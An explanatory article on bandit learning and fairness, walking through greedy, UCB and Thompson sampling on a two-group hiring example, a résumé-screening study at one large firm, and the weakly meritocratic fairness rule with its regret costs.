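# Fair allocation by one learning decision-maker, and why its guarantees do not carry over to many

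## Learning by choosing when the options are people

Lenders, employers, clinics and courts repeatedly make the same kind of decision about people, and they learn from how their earlier decisions turned out. Statisticians, economists and computer scientists study such decisions as bandit problems, in which a decision-maker chooses repeatedly among options of unknown value and sees the result only of the option it chose. The theory goes back to work on medical trials in the 1930s. Since about 2016, some researchers in the field have asked whether a decision-maker can learn this way and still treat people fairly. Most of their answers concern a single decision-maker, although a job-seeker or a borrower usually deals with many.

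The name comes from "one-armed bandit", a slang term for a slot machine. In the textbook example, a gambler faces a row of slot machines that look identical but pay out at different rates. Each machine is called an "arm". When the gambler spends a coin to learn about a machine they are unsure about, they can't spend it on the one that looks best so far.

### One interview slot, two groups

Suppose an employer fills interview slots one at a time, choosing for each slot between one applicant from group A and one from group B, say the graduates of two colleges. An interview counts as 1 if it ends in a hire and 0 otherwise. Interviews with group A succeed 70 per cent of the time and interviews with group B 50 per cent, but the employer does not know this. In bandit theory, the two groups are the arms, the 1 or 0 is the reward, and each slot is a round. A real employer would also have a résumé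 for each applicant, and bandit theory calls such information the context. *Hiring as Exploration* (Li, Raymond and Bergman, 2024) models the screening of real résumés as a bandit problem with context. The two-group case leaves context out because the difficulty arises without it.

An employer who interviews one applicant never finds out how the applicant it turned away would have done, whereas an investor who buys one stock can still look up how the others did. Lending and bail have the same problem. A bank sees repayment or default only if it makes the loan, as *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem* (2020) notes. When a judge detains a defendant before trial, nobody can observe whether the defendant would have turned up in court, and *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) stresses that risk-assessment tools aim to predict exactly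 these missing outcomes. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. An organisation's records lack these outcomes for the people it didn't choose, so a model trained on the records can't learn from them.

To measure how well a decision-maker copes, the theory uses regret, the total reward it lost compared with always having made the best choice. In the textbook form that Slivkins (2019) gives in *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits*, regret after T rounds is

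R(T) = μ\* · T − [μ(a₁) + μ(a₂) + … + μ(a_T)]

where μ\* is the average reward of the best arm and μ(a_t) is the average reward of the arm chosen in round t. Here μ\* is 0.7, and each interview that goes to group B costs 0.7 − 0.5 = 0.2. An employer that gives B 300 of its first 1,000 interviews has a regret of 60, meaning that it should expect 60 fewer hires than an employer who had known the two rates from the start. An interview with someone from A that goes badly adds nothing to regret, because it was still the right choice.

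The most important property of regret is how fast it grows with T. If regret grows in proportion to T, the employer keeps losing the same average amount per interview, and in that sense has not learned. If regret grows more slowly than T, the average loss per interview shrinks towards zero.

### How a greedy employer gets stuck

The obvious policy is greedy choice, which means always taking the option that looks best on the data so far. An employer following it would try each group once and from then on pick the group with the better average.

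The first applicant from group A fails with probability 0.3 and the first from group B succeeds with probability 0.5, so with probability 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15 the averages after two interviews are 0 for A and 1 for B. The third interview then goes to B. About half of B's applicants fail, so B's average sinks towards 0.5, but it can never reach 0 because the first success stays in the record. A's average can change only if someone from A is interviewed, so it stays at 0 and the employer never tries A again. The employer loses about 200 hires over 1,000 interviews and about 400 over 2,000.

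The 0.15 is a minimum. If both first interviews fail and a coin toss breaks ties, the first group to have a success is chosen every time after that. That group is B five times in twelve, which adds about 0.06. Even when both groups start with a success, greedy choice can still settle on B after a bad run for A.

This can happen even if the employer does not dislike group A and reasons well from the data it has. An employer that overestimates a group will keep interviewing its members and discover the mistake, but one that underestimates a group will stop interviewing them and so miss the evidence that would have corrected it.

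A wider gap between the arms makes the trap rarer but does not remove it. *Be Greedy in Multi-Armed Bandits* (Jedor, Louëdec and Perchet, 2021) uses success rates of 0.9 and 0.1. There is still a 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% chance that the better arm fails on its first try and the worse one succeeds. In 81% of runs, the greedy learner loses nothing after the first two tries, so its average loss comes from a few runs that go wrong permanently.

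Slivkins, Xu and Zuo (2025), in *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits*, worked out exactly when greedy choice can get stuck on a worse arm, for any problem with a finite list of possible reward patterns. This requires a decoy, their term for a possible state of the world in which a worse arm would be the best one, and which looks the same as the real world to anyone who tries only that arm. For the employer, a world with B at 0.5 and A at 0.3 is a decoy, because the employer can never distinguish it from the real one by interviewing only B. Where a decoy exists, greedy choice has some chance of choosing the worse arm for ever, and regret grows in proportion to time. Without a decoy, greedy choice succeeds, but so does any reasonable method. If the employer knew that the two success rates added up to 1.2, there would be no decoy, because interviewing B alone would reveal that B's rate was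 0.5 and A's was therefore 0.7.

Greedy choice does better in practice than this might suggest. Slivkins and colleagues prove only that the chance of getting stuck is above zero, and it may be very small. When contexts vary a lot from person to person and rewards depend on them in a simple way, that variation can provide the exploration. Jedor and colleagues found that greedy choice also does well when there are many arms and the run is fairly short, because it quickly lands on one of the many good ones. But with success-or-failure rewards, it discards every arm whose first try fails, including good ones. If the arms are people or groups of people, a learner such as an employer can have low regret while permanently shutting out many who would have done well.

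### A bonus for uncertainty

A crude fix is to force some exploration, which means choosing an option partly to learn about it even if another looks better now. The employer could interview a fixed number of people from each group before settling on one, or set aside a small random share of its slots for trying either group. Both methods prevent the permanent mistake, or at least make it unlikely. They are wasteful, though, because the amount of exploration does not depend on the results, so the employer keeps interviewing people from one group after the evidence clearly favors the other.

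Under the upper confidence bound rule, or UCB, the learner explores according to how much it knows about each arm. It takes the arm's average reward so far and adds a bonus that shrinks as the arm is tried more often, then chooses the arm with the highest total. In Slivkins's version the bonus is √(2 ln T / n), where n is the number of times the learner has tried the arm and ln is the natural logarithm. The bonus is this size because, with very high probability, the true average lies within that distance of the observed one, so the total is an optimistic but still believable estimate.

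In the same unlucky start, with 1,000 interviews planned, both groups have a bonus of 3.72 after one try each. Group A's total is 0 + 3.72 and group B's is 1 + 3.72, so B gets the third interview. (Totals above 1 make no sense as success rates, but only their order matters.) After two tries, B's bonus drops to 2.63. Its total is then at most 3.63, which is below A's 3.72, so A gets the fourth interview whether or not the third succeeded.

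The rule also stops exploring in time. Suppose each average is off by no more than its bonus. Then A's total is never below its true rate of 0.7. B's total is never above 0.5 plus twice B's bonus, once for the bonus itself and once for the error in B's average. UCB picks B only when B's total is higher, which requires B's bonus to be at least 0.1. That bonus falls below 0.1 after 200 × ln T tries. Over 100,000 interviews, B therefore gets at most about 2,300, and the employer loses at most about 460 hires, compared with 20,000 for a greedy employer stuck on B.

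Over 1,000 interviews, the same calculation gives an upper limit of nearly 1,400 interviews for B, which is more than the total, so the guarantee rules nothing out. UCB may well do fine over 1,000 interviews, but the theorem does not establish this, and few employers hold 100,000 interviews for one kind of job. Theoretical guarantees for learning decision-makers often describe a length of run that few organisations reach.

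This guarantee is still close to the best available. Tze Leung Lai and Herbert Robbins had shown that regret must grow at least as fast as the logarithm of the number of rounds, whatever the method. Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer then showed in *Finite-time Analysis of the Multiarmed Bandit Problem* (2002) that simple rules, including UCB, achieve that logarithmic rate at every point in the run, not only in the long term.

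UCB involves no randomness, so it always makes the same choice given the same records. The résumé-screening rule of Li and colleagues is also deterministic. It scores each applicant by predicted success plus a bonus for being unlike the people already in the data, and interviews are assigned by that score alone.

### Drawing a plausible value

Thompson sampling, which W. R. Thompson proposed in 1933, explores by chance instead. The learner tallies each arm's successes S and failures F and uses them to form a probability curve over the arm's possible success rates, the Beta(S + 1, F + 1) distribution. With no data, the curve is flat and every rate from 0 to 1 is equally likely. As results come in, the curve narrows around the observed average. In each round, the learner draws one value at random from each arm's curve, chooses the arm with the highest draw, and updates that arm's tally with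 the result.

After the unlucky start, group A has one failure and its curve leans towards low rates, while group B has one success and its curve leans towards high ones. A's draw beats B's, and A gets the third interview, with probability 1/6. Suppose A keeps missing out until B has had several hundred interviews. B's draws are then close to 0.5, but A's curve has not changed, and a draw from it exceeds 0.5 one time in four. On average, B gets three more interviews before A gets another. A's chance does not fade while it waits, whereas greedy choice gives A no such lasting chance.

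*Analysis of Thompson Sampling for the multi-armed bandit problem* (Agrawal and Goyal, 2011) gave the first proof that this method matches the logarithmic rate, almost eighty years after the method was introduced. With two arms whose average rewards differ by Δ, regret grows no faster than a constant times (ln T)/Δ + 1/Δ³. The proof uses the waiting times described in the last paragraph. Once the worse arm has been tried enough times, its draws stay near its true rate, and the better arm is chosen whenever its own draw is above that rate. The hard part was to bound the wait when the better arm has been tried only a few times, mostly with bad results. For N arms, *Further Optimal Regret Bounds for Thompson Sampling* (2012) added a bound of a constant times √(NT ln T), which does not depend on Δ.

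Randomized methods have a practical advantage when results arrive late, as in hiring, where it can take months to learn how a choice turned out. UCB repeats the same choice until new data arrives, while Thompson sampling spreads its choices. Agrawal and Goyal point to experiments in which Thompson sampling performed better under delay than other methods.

Exploration thus does not require a lottery. In *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized*, Jain, Creel and Wilson (2024) describe earlier work on learning under uncertainty as using random methods to help one decision-maker improve its own results, citing Agrawal and Goyal's paper as an example. The description fits Thompson sampling, but an employer that only wants to learn can use UCB, which does not choose at random. The employer's interest in learning is therefore not enough to justify a lottery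 among applicants, and anyone who wants one for the applicants' sake needs a different argument.

### People as arms and people as recipients

People can be either the arms in a bandit problem or the recipients of the arms. In the interview case they are the arms, or members of the groups that are the arms. *Fairness in Learning* (Joseph, Kearns and colleagues, 2016) models lending this way, with each population as an arm and one person's loan application as the context, and the lender picks whom to fund. In a drug trial the arms are the treatments, which the doctor tries on patients.

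Berry (2025), in *Adaptive Bayesian Clinical Trials*, works through a trial with two untested drugs and four patients, where the aim is to cure as many of the four as possible. Suppose drug 1 cures the first patient and fails the second. Its expected success rate is now 1/2, the same as that of drug 2, which nobody has taken. The best plan gives the third patient drug 2, because its result is more useful for choosing the fourth patient's drug. The fourth patient's chance of a cure is 7/12 if the third takes drug 2 and 11/20 if the third takes drug 1. With a hundred patients, Berry puts the best plan's expected success rate at about 0.65, compared with 0.67 for a doctor who knew the better drug from the start and 0.5 for one who ignored the accumulating results.

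Most clinical trials assign patients in fixed, equal proportions, whatever the results so far. With K drugs on trial, an average of (K − 1)/K of the patients therefore get a drug other than the best one, according to *Bayesian adaptive bandit-based designs using the Gittins index for multi-armed trials*. Berry thinks that treating patients well inside a trial matters as much as treating them well afterwards. He reports that for years he failed to persuade the people who run trials, who have traditionally aimed for reliable knowledge about a treatment.

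The two arrangements differ in who receives the reward. In the trial, the reward is a patient's recovery, so a doctor who maximises total reward also maximises the number of patients who get better, and the moral question is how to share risk among them. In hiring, the reward goes to the employer, and an applicant who gets no interview affects the total only through the hire the employer may have missed. The formal labels do not determine which situation applies. In the model of Li and colleagues, the two arms are "interview" and "do not interview" and the applicant's résumé is the context, so applicants formally resemble patients. But they still compete for a limited number of slots, and the reward still goes to the employer.

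UCB and Thompson sampling were both built to raise the learner's total reward, and their regret guarantees cover only that total, not how the losses fall on particular people. Even the successful UCB run above gave its third interview to the applicant from B, who was less likely to succeed than the one from A. *Fair Algorithms for Infinite and Contextual Bandits* (2016) points out that methods of this type choose less qualified applicants over more qualified ones in some rounds, and that their regret guarantees allow it. An employer who already knew every success rate could always choose the best applicant, so the conflict between reward and fairness arises only while the employer is still learning those rates. Joseph and colleagues treat fairness as an additional constraint on the learner, and they proved that meeting it always slows learning.

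## Exploration that pays the employer: the evidence from hiring

Li and colleagues asked whether an employer that explores only for its own benefit would also interview a wider range of people. Using the hiring records of one large American company, they built two résumé-screening models, one that explores and one that doesn't, and compared both with the company's recruiters. Neither model has a fairness constraint. They estimate that the exploring model would have more than doubled both the share of interviews going to Black and Hispanic applicants and the share of interviews that led to a hire. They circulated the study as a working paper in 2020 and published it in the *Review of Economic Studies* in 2026. It is the main empirical support for the idea that exploration can help an employer and its applicants at once, though the evidence that it helps applicants is weaker than those two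 figures suggest.

### One company's applicants

The company, a Fortune 500 firm that the study does not name, was hiring for jobs in consulting, financial analysis and data science. It received 88,666 applications between January 2016 and April 2019, about 200 for each opening. Recruiters screened applicants using only what they had submitted online, and rejected 95% of them. Even so, only one interview in ten led to a hire. Black and Hispanic applicants submitted 13% of the applications and got under 5% of the jobs.

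Li and colleagues measure an applicant's quality by whether an interview would end in a hire, meaning an offer that the applicant accepts. They trained both models on the results of 2,617 interviews from 2016 and 2017, then ran them on the 39,947 applications that arrived between January 2018 and April 2019. Each month the models had to pick as many people as the recruiters had, a total of 2,275 over the period.

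One is a supervised-learning model, which learns from past cases whose results are known. It predicts each applicant's chance of being hired from their education, work history, demographics and the type of job, then picks the applicants with the highest predictions. It is the greedy employer of the two-group example, with the addition of résumé data. Given one past interviewee who got the job and one who didn't, it ranks the successful one higher 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Li and colleagues believe that most commercial screening products work like this.

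### A bonus for being unusual

The other model, the UCB model, starts with the same predictions and adds a bonus:

score(x) = p̂(x) + α · √[(x − x̄)ᵀ V⁻¹ (x − x̄)]

Here x is the numerical list of an applicant's characteristics, p̂(x) is the predicted chance of a hire, and x̄ is the average list. The matrix V records how much each characteristic varies, and how the characteristics vary together, among the people whose results are already in the data. The square root measures how far an applicant is from the average, giving more weight to differences in characteristics that hardly vary in the data. The number α sets the weight on exploration.

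Suppose the model uses a single characteristic, whether someone attended a community college, and 26 of 2,600 past interviewees did. Two new applicants both have a predicted chance of 10%, and only one of them went to a community college. The square root is 0.195 for that applicant and 0.002 for the other. With the study's α of 1.96, the bonuses are 0.38 and 0.004, and the scores are 0.48 and 0.10. The community-college applicant gets the interview, and would still get it if the other applicant's predicted chance were 40%. After another 100 interviews with people from community colleges, the bonus for a community-college applicant would drop to 0.17, and the prediction would count for more.

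The rule comes from Li, Lu and Zhou (2017), who proved in *Provably Optimal Algorithms for Generalized Linear Contextual Bandits* that its regret grows no faster than roughly d√T, where d is the number of characteristics and T the number of rounds. Their proof requires α to grow with both. The hiring study fixes α at 1.96, the usual figure for a 95% confidence interval, so the guarantee does not strictly apply and support for the model has to come from its results.

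After every batch of 100 applicants, Li and colleagues refitted each model with the results of the people it had picked. But they had a result only if the recruiters had interviewed that person in real life. In their example, the UCB model picks 50 theatre majors of whom the recruiters had interviewed five, so only five results go into the data. The model's uncertainty about theatre majors therefore stays higher than it would in live use, which keeps their bonus higher, and the model goes on picking more of them. The study's figures for how many unusual applicants the UCB model would interview may therefore be somewhat too high.

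### Who would have got the interviews

The company had every applicant's race, ethnicity and gender on record, interviewed or not, so Li and colleagues could compare the demographics of the three sets of picks directly. The hire rates in the last column are harder to establish, because only the recruiters' rate comes from simply counting hires.

| Who picks | Black or Hispanic | Asian | White | Women | Interviews ending in a hire |
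|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (All applicants) | 13.3% | 58.2% | 28.5% | 34% | – |
| Recruiters | 9.4% | 56.8% | 33.8% | 34% | 10% |
| Supervised model | 4.2% | 55.5% | 40.2% | 41% | 32% (estimate) |
| UCB model | 24.3% | 42.6% | 33.0% | 38% | 27% (estimate) |

The supervised model would have more than halved the Black and Hispanic share of interviews, and the UCB model would have raised it well above their share of applications. The extra interviews came almost entirely out of Asian applicants' share. Black and Hispanic applicants got only slightly larger exploration bonuses on average, but because only about one applicant in eighteen gets an interview, a small increase in score can probably move many people above the cutoff.

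### Estimating hires that never happened

The models often picked people the recruiters had rejected, which raises the selective labels problem again. Li and colleagues dealt with it in three ways.

The simplest was to look only at the 2,275 people who were interviewed. Li and colleagues ranked them by each model's score and by the score of a third model, trained to imitate the recruiters, then compared the people on whom the rankings disagreed. Among people in the top half of the supervised model's ranking but not the imitation model's, 17% got the job, against 7% of those in the top half of the imitation model's ranking only. The same comparison for the UCB model gave 17% against 6%. This test assumes that the recruiters had not weeded out the weakest applicants before the interviews. If they had, their judgement could look worthless among the people interviewed while still being useful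 across all applicants.

To cover the full applicant pool, they reweighted the interviewees. Suppose the recruiters interviewed one in twenty applicants of some type and the model would have interviewed all of them. Each interviewee of that type then counts twenty times, to also represent the nineteen who were not interviewed. The 32% and 27% figures come from this reweighting.

Reweighting works only if the recruiters had no useful information that the data lack, and if every type of applicant the model picks had some chance of being selected by the recruiters. The second condition seems to hold, since none of the models' picks had an estimated chance at or near zero. The first is plausible because recruiters never met the applicants, although they could see some details missing from the data. For instance, they could see which university an applicant attended, while the data record only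 its rank. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) relies on the same two conditions to get a single answer. The paper's results give only a range when the human decision-maker may have seen more than the algorithm.

Li and colleagues checked the first condition using the company's random assignment of applicants to recruiters, some of whom were much more lenient than others. If recruiters could judge qualities that the data miss, the strict ones, who passed only their preferred applicants on to interview, should have had a larger share of their interviewees hired. They didn't, and if anything the lenient recruiters had a slightly larger share hired.

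The random assignment also allowed a test that doesn't need the reweighting. Borderline applicants are those whom a lenient recruiter would interview and a strict one would not. Li and colleagues estimate that 8.5% of borderline applicants with above-median UCB scores would get the job, against 6.3% of those below. That gap of 2.2 percentage points is smaller than the standard error on the higher figure alone, which is 2.6. The difference is only slightly clearer for the supervised model, at 8.5% against 5.6%. This method assumes that strict and lenient recruiters rank applicants in much the same order. It also leaves out anyone whom even a lenient recruiter would reject, and an exploring model is most likely to add these people.

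Together, the three methods give good evidence that either model would have found more hireable people than the recruiters did, but they do not show which model would have found more. Li and colleagues found no statistically significant difference in hire rates between the two models, and by the end of the period their estimates were nearly identical.

The size of the gain over the recruiters is less certain than its direction. A 27% hire rate on 2,275 interviews would mean about 610 hires, but the company made about 230 from the same number. It presumably had far fewer than 610 vacancies. The study treats each applicant's chance of being hired as fixed, regardless of the other candidates, but interviewers with twice as many good candidates would have to turn more of them down. A company using either model would be more likely to cut interviews than to increase hires.

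### Prediction paid, and exploration might

The supervised model does not explore, and it beat the recruiters by at least as much as the UCB model did, so the improvement over the recruiters came from better prediction. Exploration changed the mix of people, and it may have reduced hires by about five points or not at all.

The real data did not show the later benefit of exploring. Li and colleagues saw no sign that either model learned anything over the 16 months. They suggest that the period was too short and that there were too few usable results. This is reasonable, since the models could learn only from people the recruiters had also chosen.

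They therefore ran a simulation that kept the real applicants but made up their results, raising the quality of Black applicants steadily through 2018 until every one of them would be hired if interviewed. The UCB model at first interviewed more Black applicants because of their exploration bonus, and its predictions for them rose as they succeeded. The supervised model started with so few Black interviewees that it took far longer to adapt, though it did catch up. UCB's advantage was largest for groups that the supervised model seldom picked at first.

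Exploration seems to protect the employer against changes in the applicant pool. But no real group goes from a low hire rate to a perfect one in a year, and the study does not establish how much exploration would help with smaller changes.

### Hiding race, and setting a quota

Both models use race and gender as inputs, which is legally risky for an American employer. Li and colleagues reran the UCB model without race, ethnicity or gender. The Black and Hispanic share of its picks fell from 24% to 14%, still above the recruiters' 9.4%, and the estimated hire rate dropped slightly. The Asian share rose from 43% to 63% and the White share fell from 33% to 23%.

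The jump in Asian applicants follows from how the bonus works. When the model's inputs included race, being Asian was a very common characteristic, so Asian applicants looked more familiar and got smaller bonuses. Without race, the same applicants stood out for their less common education and work histories, and their bonuses went up. Removing race from the inputs moved a fifth of the interviews to a different group, though nothing about the applicants or their prospects had changed.

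Li and colleagues also tried the supervised model with a quota that made its picks match the make-up of the applicant pool. Its hire rate fell to about 10%, no better than the recruiters'. They attribute the drop to hiring being done on a rolling basis. The quota applied to every batch of 100 applicants, which has room for five or six interviews, so the model picked about one Black or Hispanic applicant per batch, however many strong ones the batch contained. The UCB model could pick several from one batch and none from the next.

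This is weak evidence against quotas in general. The quota shifted about one interview in six from one group to another. Even if everyone who lost an interview would have been hired, and none of their replacements were, the rate would have fallen only from 32% to about 15%. The rest of the drop must come from reshuffling within batches or from noise in the estimates. A quota applied over a whole year might lower the rate much less.

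### Nobody has run it on real applicants

The UCB model has never decided a real application. Li and colleagues say the ideal test would randomly assign applicants to recruiters, a supervised model or an exploring model, but they had only archived records. They reviewed industry surveys and found no report of a firm using a bandit method for hiring.

Companies sometimes allow experiments of this kind. Jabarian and Henkel (2025), in *Voice AI in Firms*, randomly assigned 70,000 applicants to a human interviewer, an AI voice interviewer or a choice between the two, and found that the AI interviews led to 12% more job offers. But human recruiters still made every decision, and the experiment involved no exploration.

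Work on exploration itself has not gone beyond prototypes, simulations and laboratory plans. *Humble AI in the real-world* (2025) describes a prototype that shows recruiters a separate table of the candidates whose ranking is most uncertain and lets them choose how many to see. Lee, Chao and Duenyas (2026), in *Sequential Hiring of Contingent Workers Through Learning-Based Optimization*, designed a UCB-type policy for a firm that hires temporary workers, learns from their output and pays for each replacement. The policy's goal is profit, and they tested it only in numerical experiments.

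A live system's effect would also depend on whether managers follow its advice. *Can exploratory algorithms reduce discrimination in hiring?* (Baumann and Kübler, 2025) is a registered experiment on this question. Participants play managers who hire men or women for a sports quiz designed so that men do no better on average. Some get advice from an algorithm that favours the less familiar group, some from one that favours the group with the better record, and some get none. The researchers planned a pilot of 120 people, and the registry entry, last updated in September 2025, lists no results.

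### Why the bonus is not a fairness rule

There is some reason to think that exploration is fair as well as profitable. Unlike the greedy employer in the two-group example, an exploring employer does not dismiss a group on little evidence, and the UCB model would have selected for interview many people whom the company's recruiters overlooked.

But the uncertainty bonus favors applicants from groups that are uncommon in the employer's data, and a group can be common there and still be at a disadvantage. Asian applicants were the majority at this company and lost places under the UCB model. In *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) studied 4 million applications that one vendor's algorithms had screened for many employers. About 15% of applications from Asian applicants and about 26% of those from Black applicants went to positions where the outcomes counted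 as adverse impact on their group under American discrimination standards. An uncertainty bonus would not help a group in that position if the employer already had plenty of data on it.

The bonus is also temporary. Li and colleagues point out that the gains in diversity would not last if the people it brought in turned out weaker on the company's measure. When they simulated a fall in the quality of minority applicants, the UCB model drastically cut the number it picked. An employer may well want that, but it leaves no applicant with a guaranteed place. Unlike a fairness rule, which limits what the employer may do to applicants whatever it learns, the bonus sets no limits.

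A "weaker" applicant here is one with a lower chance of being approved by this company's interviewers and managers and accepting the job. If interviewers mark down people from some background, the model records failures and lowers its prediction for the next such applicant. Exploration teaches an employer how its own process treats a group, but does not correct bias in that process. Li and colleagues accept this, and describe their results as a test of whether the models improve decisions by the firm's own standards. They tried to check those standards against job performance, but only 296 of the nearly 49,000 applicants in the training data had performance ratings. In that small and unrepresentative group, the recruiters' preferences were associated with worse ratings, while the UCB model's scores had no clear link to ratings but were positively associated with promotion.

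Interviewing more people from underrepresented groups may not lead to hiring many more of them. Parasurama and Ipeirotis (2025), in *Algorithmic Hiring and Diversity*, used nearly 800,000 applications to eight technology firms to simulate shortlists with equal numbers of men and women. Equal shortlists did little to raise the share of women hired when the screening algorithm judged people much as the hiring managers did. Because fewer women applied, the algorithm had to lower its cut-off for them, and the women added this way tended to score lower with the managers too. The UCB model might have the same problem, because Li and colleagues trained it to predict the company's hiring decisions and the bonus lets in people with lower predictions. Black and Hispanic applicants, who made up 24% of its picks for interview, could therefore get a smaller share of the jobs. However, their share of the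 picks did not fall over the 16 months, which suggests that those picked were doing well enough in interviews to keep their predictions up.

The gains from exploring go to the employer, though Li and colleagues note that these gains might shrink if rival firms adopted similar models and competed for the same people. An applicant with a 40% chance who loses an interview to someone with a 10% chance gets nothing in return. The employer can justify the choice as a way to gain information, but not by claiming that the better candidate got the interview.

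## Never favouring a worse candidate over a better one

In 2016, Joseph and colleagues proposed a rule that a decision-maker may give one person a higher chance than another only if that person really is better by the decision-maker's own measure. The rule applies from the first round, when the decision-maker knows almost nothing about anyone.

In their model, k applicants arrive in each round, one from each of k groups. The learner gives each applicant a chance of selection and then draws one. Write p_j(t) for applicant j's chance in round t, x_j for the application, and f_j for the unknown function that turns an application from group j into an expected reward. An algorithm is δ-fair if, for every sequence of applications and every set of reward distributions, the following holds with probability at least 1 − δ for all rounds t and all pairs of applicants j and j′:

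p_j(t) > p_j′(t) only if f_j(x_j) > f_j′(x_j′)

This literature calls the expected reward merit. Without context, each arm has one fixed average reward, and the condition compares those averages.

The allowance δ covers the whole run, not each round separately. With δ at 0.05, there is at least a 95% chance that the learner never once prefers someone without justification. Two applicants of equal merit must get equal chances, because neither is better. But the learner does not have to give a better applicant a higher chance. A decision-maker that drew lots among all applicants for ever would satisfy the rule perfectly, which is why *Fair Algorithms for Infinite and Contextual Bandits* calls it "weakly meritocratic". (Similar names can mean other things. In *Meritocratic Fairness via K-Shapley Values in Budgeted Combinatorial Bandits with Full-Bandit Feedback* (2026), "meritocratic fairness"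 means chances exactly proportional to merit.)

The rule compares individuals and does not require equal results between groups. If members of one group are on average less likely to repay, a lender may make fewer loans to them. But it cannot give a member of that group a lower chance of a loan than other applicants that day if that member is at least as likely to repay. Because each group has its own function, the same test score can count for less if a student's family pays for tutors.

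### The best policy already obeys the rule

The rule costs a lender money while it is still learning applicants' merit. A lender that already knew everyone's merit would satisfy the rule at no cost, because it would pick the best applicant anyway and draw lots between ties.

The learner does not know the true ranking of the applicants, and its fairness guarantee has to hold whichever ranking is true. In the two-group example, both UCB and Thompson sampling broke the rule at the third interview. UCB gave the interview to group B with certainty, and Thompson sampling gave group A only a 1/6 chance, although A was better. Neither learner could have known this, but the rule still applied. To be safe, a learner can favour one applicant over another only once the data have nearly ruled out that the other is at least as good. Until then, it must give both the same chance.

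### Links, chains and lotteries

Joseph and colleagues turned this reasoning into an algorithm for the case without context, called FairBandits. It keeps an average and a confidence interval for each arm, and every interval starts as [0, 1]. In each round it finds the arm whose interval reaches highest. It treats two arms as linked if their intervals overlap, and as chained if a series of links connects them. It then draws one arm with equal probability from the top arm and all arms chained to it, and updates the drawn arm's interval with the result. Any arm outside the chain is permanently excluded from the draw.

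An arm's interval extends on each side of its average by

√( ln[(π(t + 1))² / (3δ)] / (2n) )

where n is the number of times the learner has tried the arm, t is the round and π is the usual 3.14. This width makes it very likely, with probability at least 1 − δ, that every interval contains the true average throughout the run. If they all do, then anyone outside the chain really is worse than everyone inside it, and those inside all have the same chance. The algorithm is therefore δ-fair.

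Suppose three applicants have the intervals [0.50, 0.66], [0.62, 0.80] and [0.76, 0.92]. The first and third intervals do not overlap, so the learner is confident that the third applicant is better than the first. But the first and second applicants might both have a merit of 0.64, so their chances must be equal. The second and third might both have a merit of 0.78, so theirs must be equal too. Each applicant therefore gets one chance in three, although the learner can already rank the first and third.

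If the true merits lie in the middle of the intervals, at 0.58, 0.71 and 0.84, the lottery yields 0.71 per round on average, which is 0.13 less than always choosing the best applicant. The intervals stop overlapping once each extends less than 0.065 on either side of its centre. For the second applicant, that takes nearly twice as many tries as the learner has made so far.

If the employer choosing between groups A and B sets δ to 0.05, and the observed averages match the true rates of 0.7 and 0.5, the intervals separate when each extends less than 0.1 on either side. This takes about 965 interviews with each group. So the employer tosses a fair coin for roughly the first 1,930 interviews, loses about 193 hires by doing so, and interviews only group A from then on. An employer with 1,000 interviews to fill would toss the coin every time and lose about 100 hires, half as many as a greedy employer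 stuck on B but far more than one that had settled on A.

### Why the cost grows with the cube of the number of options

After t rounds, an arm still in the lottery has had about t/k tries. The width of an interval shrinks with the square root of the number of tries, so it is about √(k/t), ignoring constants and logarithms. A chain of at most k intervals connects any arm in the lottery to the best one, so no arm in the lottery is worse than the best by more than about k × √(k/t), and the learner's expected loss in round t is at most that much. The sum of 1/√t over T rounds is about 2√T, so the total loss is at most about 2√(k³T). Joseph and colleagues proved a bound of order √(k³T ln(Tk/δ)), which includes the logarithms.

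A learner can lose at most 1 per round, so a regret bound is informative only once it falls below T, the number of rounds. Without the fairness rule, the comparable bound for k options is about √(kT), which falls below T after roughly k rounds. With the rule, the bound is √(k³T), which falls below T only after roughly k³ rounds. For 10 options, that is about 1,000 rounds instead of 10, and for 100 options, about a million instead of 100.

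Joseph and colleagues also proved a matching lower bound, so no cleverer algorithm can avoid this. Their proof uses k options whose possible merits are evenly spaced from about 1/3 to about 2/3, at intervals of 1/(3k). Each option has one of two adjacent values with equal probability, so any two neighbouring options have the same merit one time in four. To learn which value an option has, the learner must detect a difference of 1/(3k), which takes on the order of k² tries. Until it has done this for at least one option, it cannot rule out any of the possible ties, so all k options stay in a single lottery. Each option then gets only one round in k, so trying any one of them k² times takes k³ rounds. During those rounds, the lottery's average reward is about 1/2 per round, while the best option's is at least 2/3.

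The orders of magnitude also leave out constants, which are not small. With ten options, one step on the ladder is 0.033. Telling a success rate of 0.5 from 0.533 at the usual 95% standard takes about 860 tries per option, so the lottery among all ten would last nearly 9,000 rounds. With 100 options, it would last nearly 9 million.

The ladder is a worst case. If one option were far better than the rest, its interval would stop overlapping theirs after a few tries, and the lottery would include only that option. This may happen often in a small field but is less likely in a large one, where any two options are more likely to have another between them that links them.

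Joseph and colleagues point out that their lower bound on the loss from fairness still applies if we weaken the rule to require only equal chances for people of exactly equal merit. The loss arises because people might be tied, and the weaker rule protects tied people too.

### Fair learners have to know what they know

When the learner has context, such as a loan application, how much it loses by being fair depends on how hard it is to be sure of someone's merit. *Knows What It Knows*, by Li, Littman and Walsh, had already defined a learner that receives cases one at a time and, for each, either makes a prediction or answers "I don't know" and then sees a result. With high probability, all its predictions must be close to the truth. Such a learner is judged by the largest number of times it might have to answer "I don't know".

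Joseph and colleagues proved that fair learning and "knows what it knows" learning are nearly the same problem. A fair learner can be built by giving each group its own "knows what it knows" predictor. If any predictor returns "I don't know" for today's applicant, the learner draws lots among all the applicants. Otherwise, it puts a small interval around each prediction and runs the chain lottery as before. It loses a lot only in rounds when some predictor returns "I don't know", and the number of those rounds is limited.

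The conversion in the other direction shows why a fair learner must be sure of applicants' merit. To find an applicant's merit, we can compare them with an invented rival whose merit we set to 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on, and see what chances the fair learner would give each of them at each setting. The learner may favour only the better of the two, so the point at which its preference switches reveals the applicant's merit. If it gives them equal chances at two or more settings, it has not determined the applicant's merit, and it loses reward in at least one of those settings. A fair learner with low regret can do this only rarely, so it must learn nearly everyone's merit accurately, whereas an ordinary learner needs to learn only who is best.

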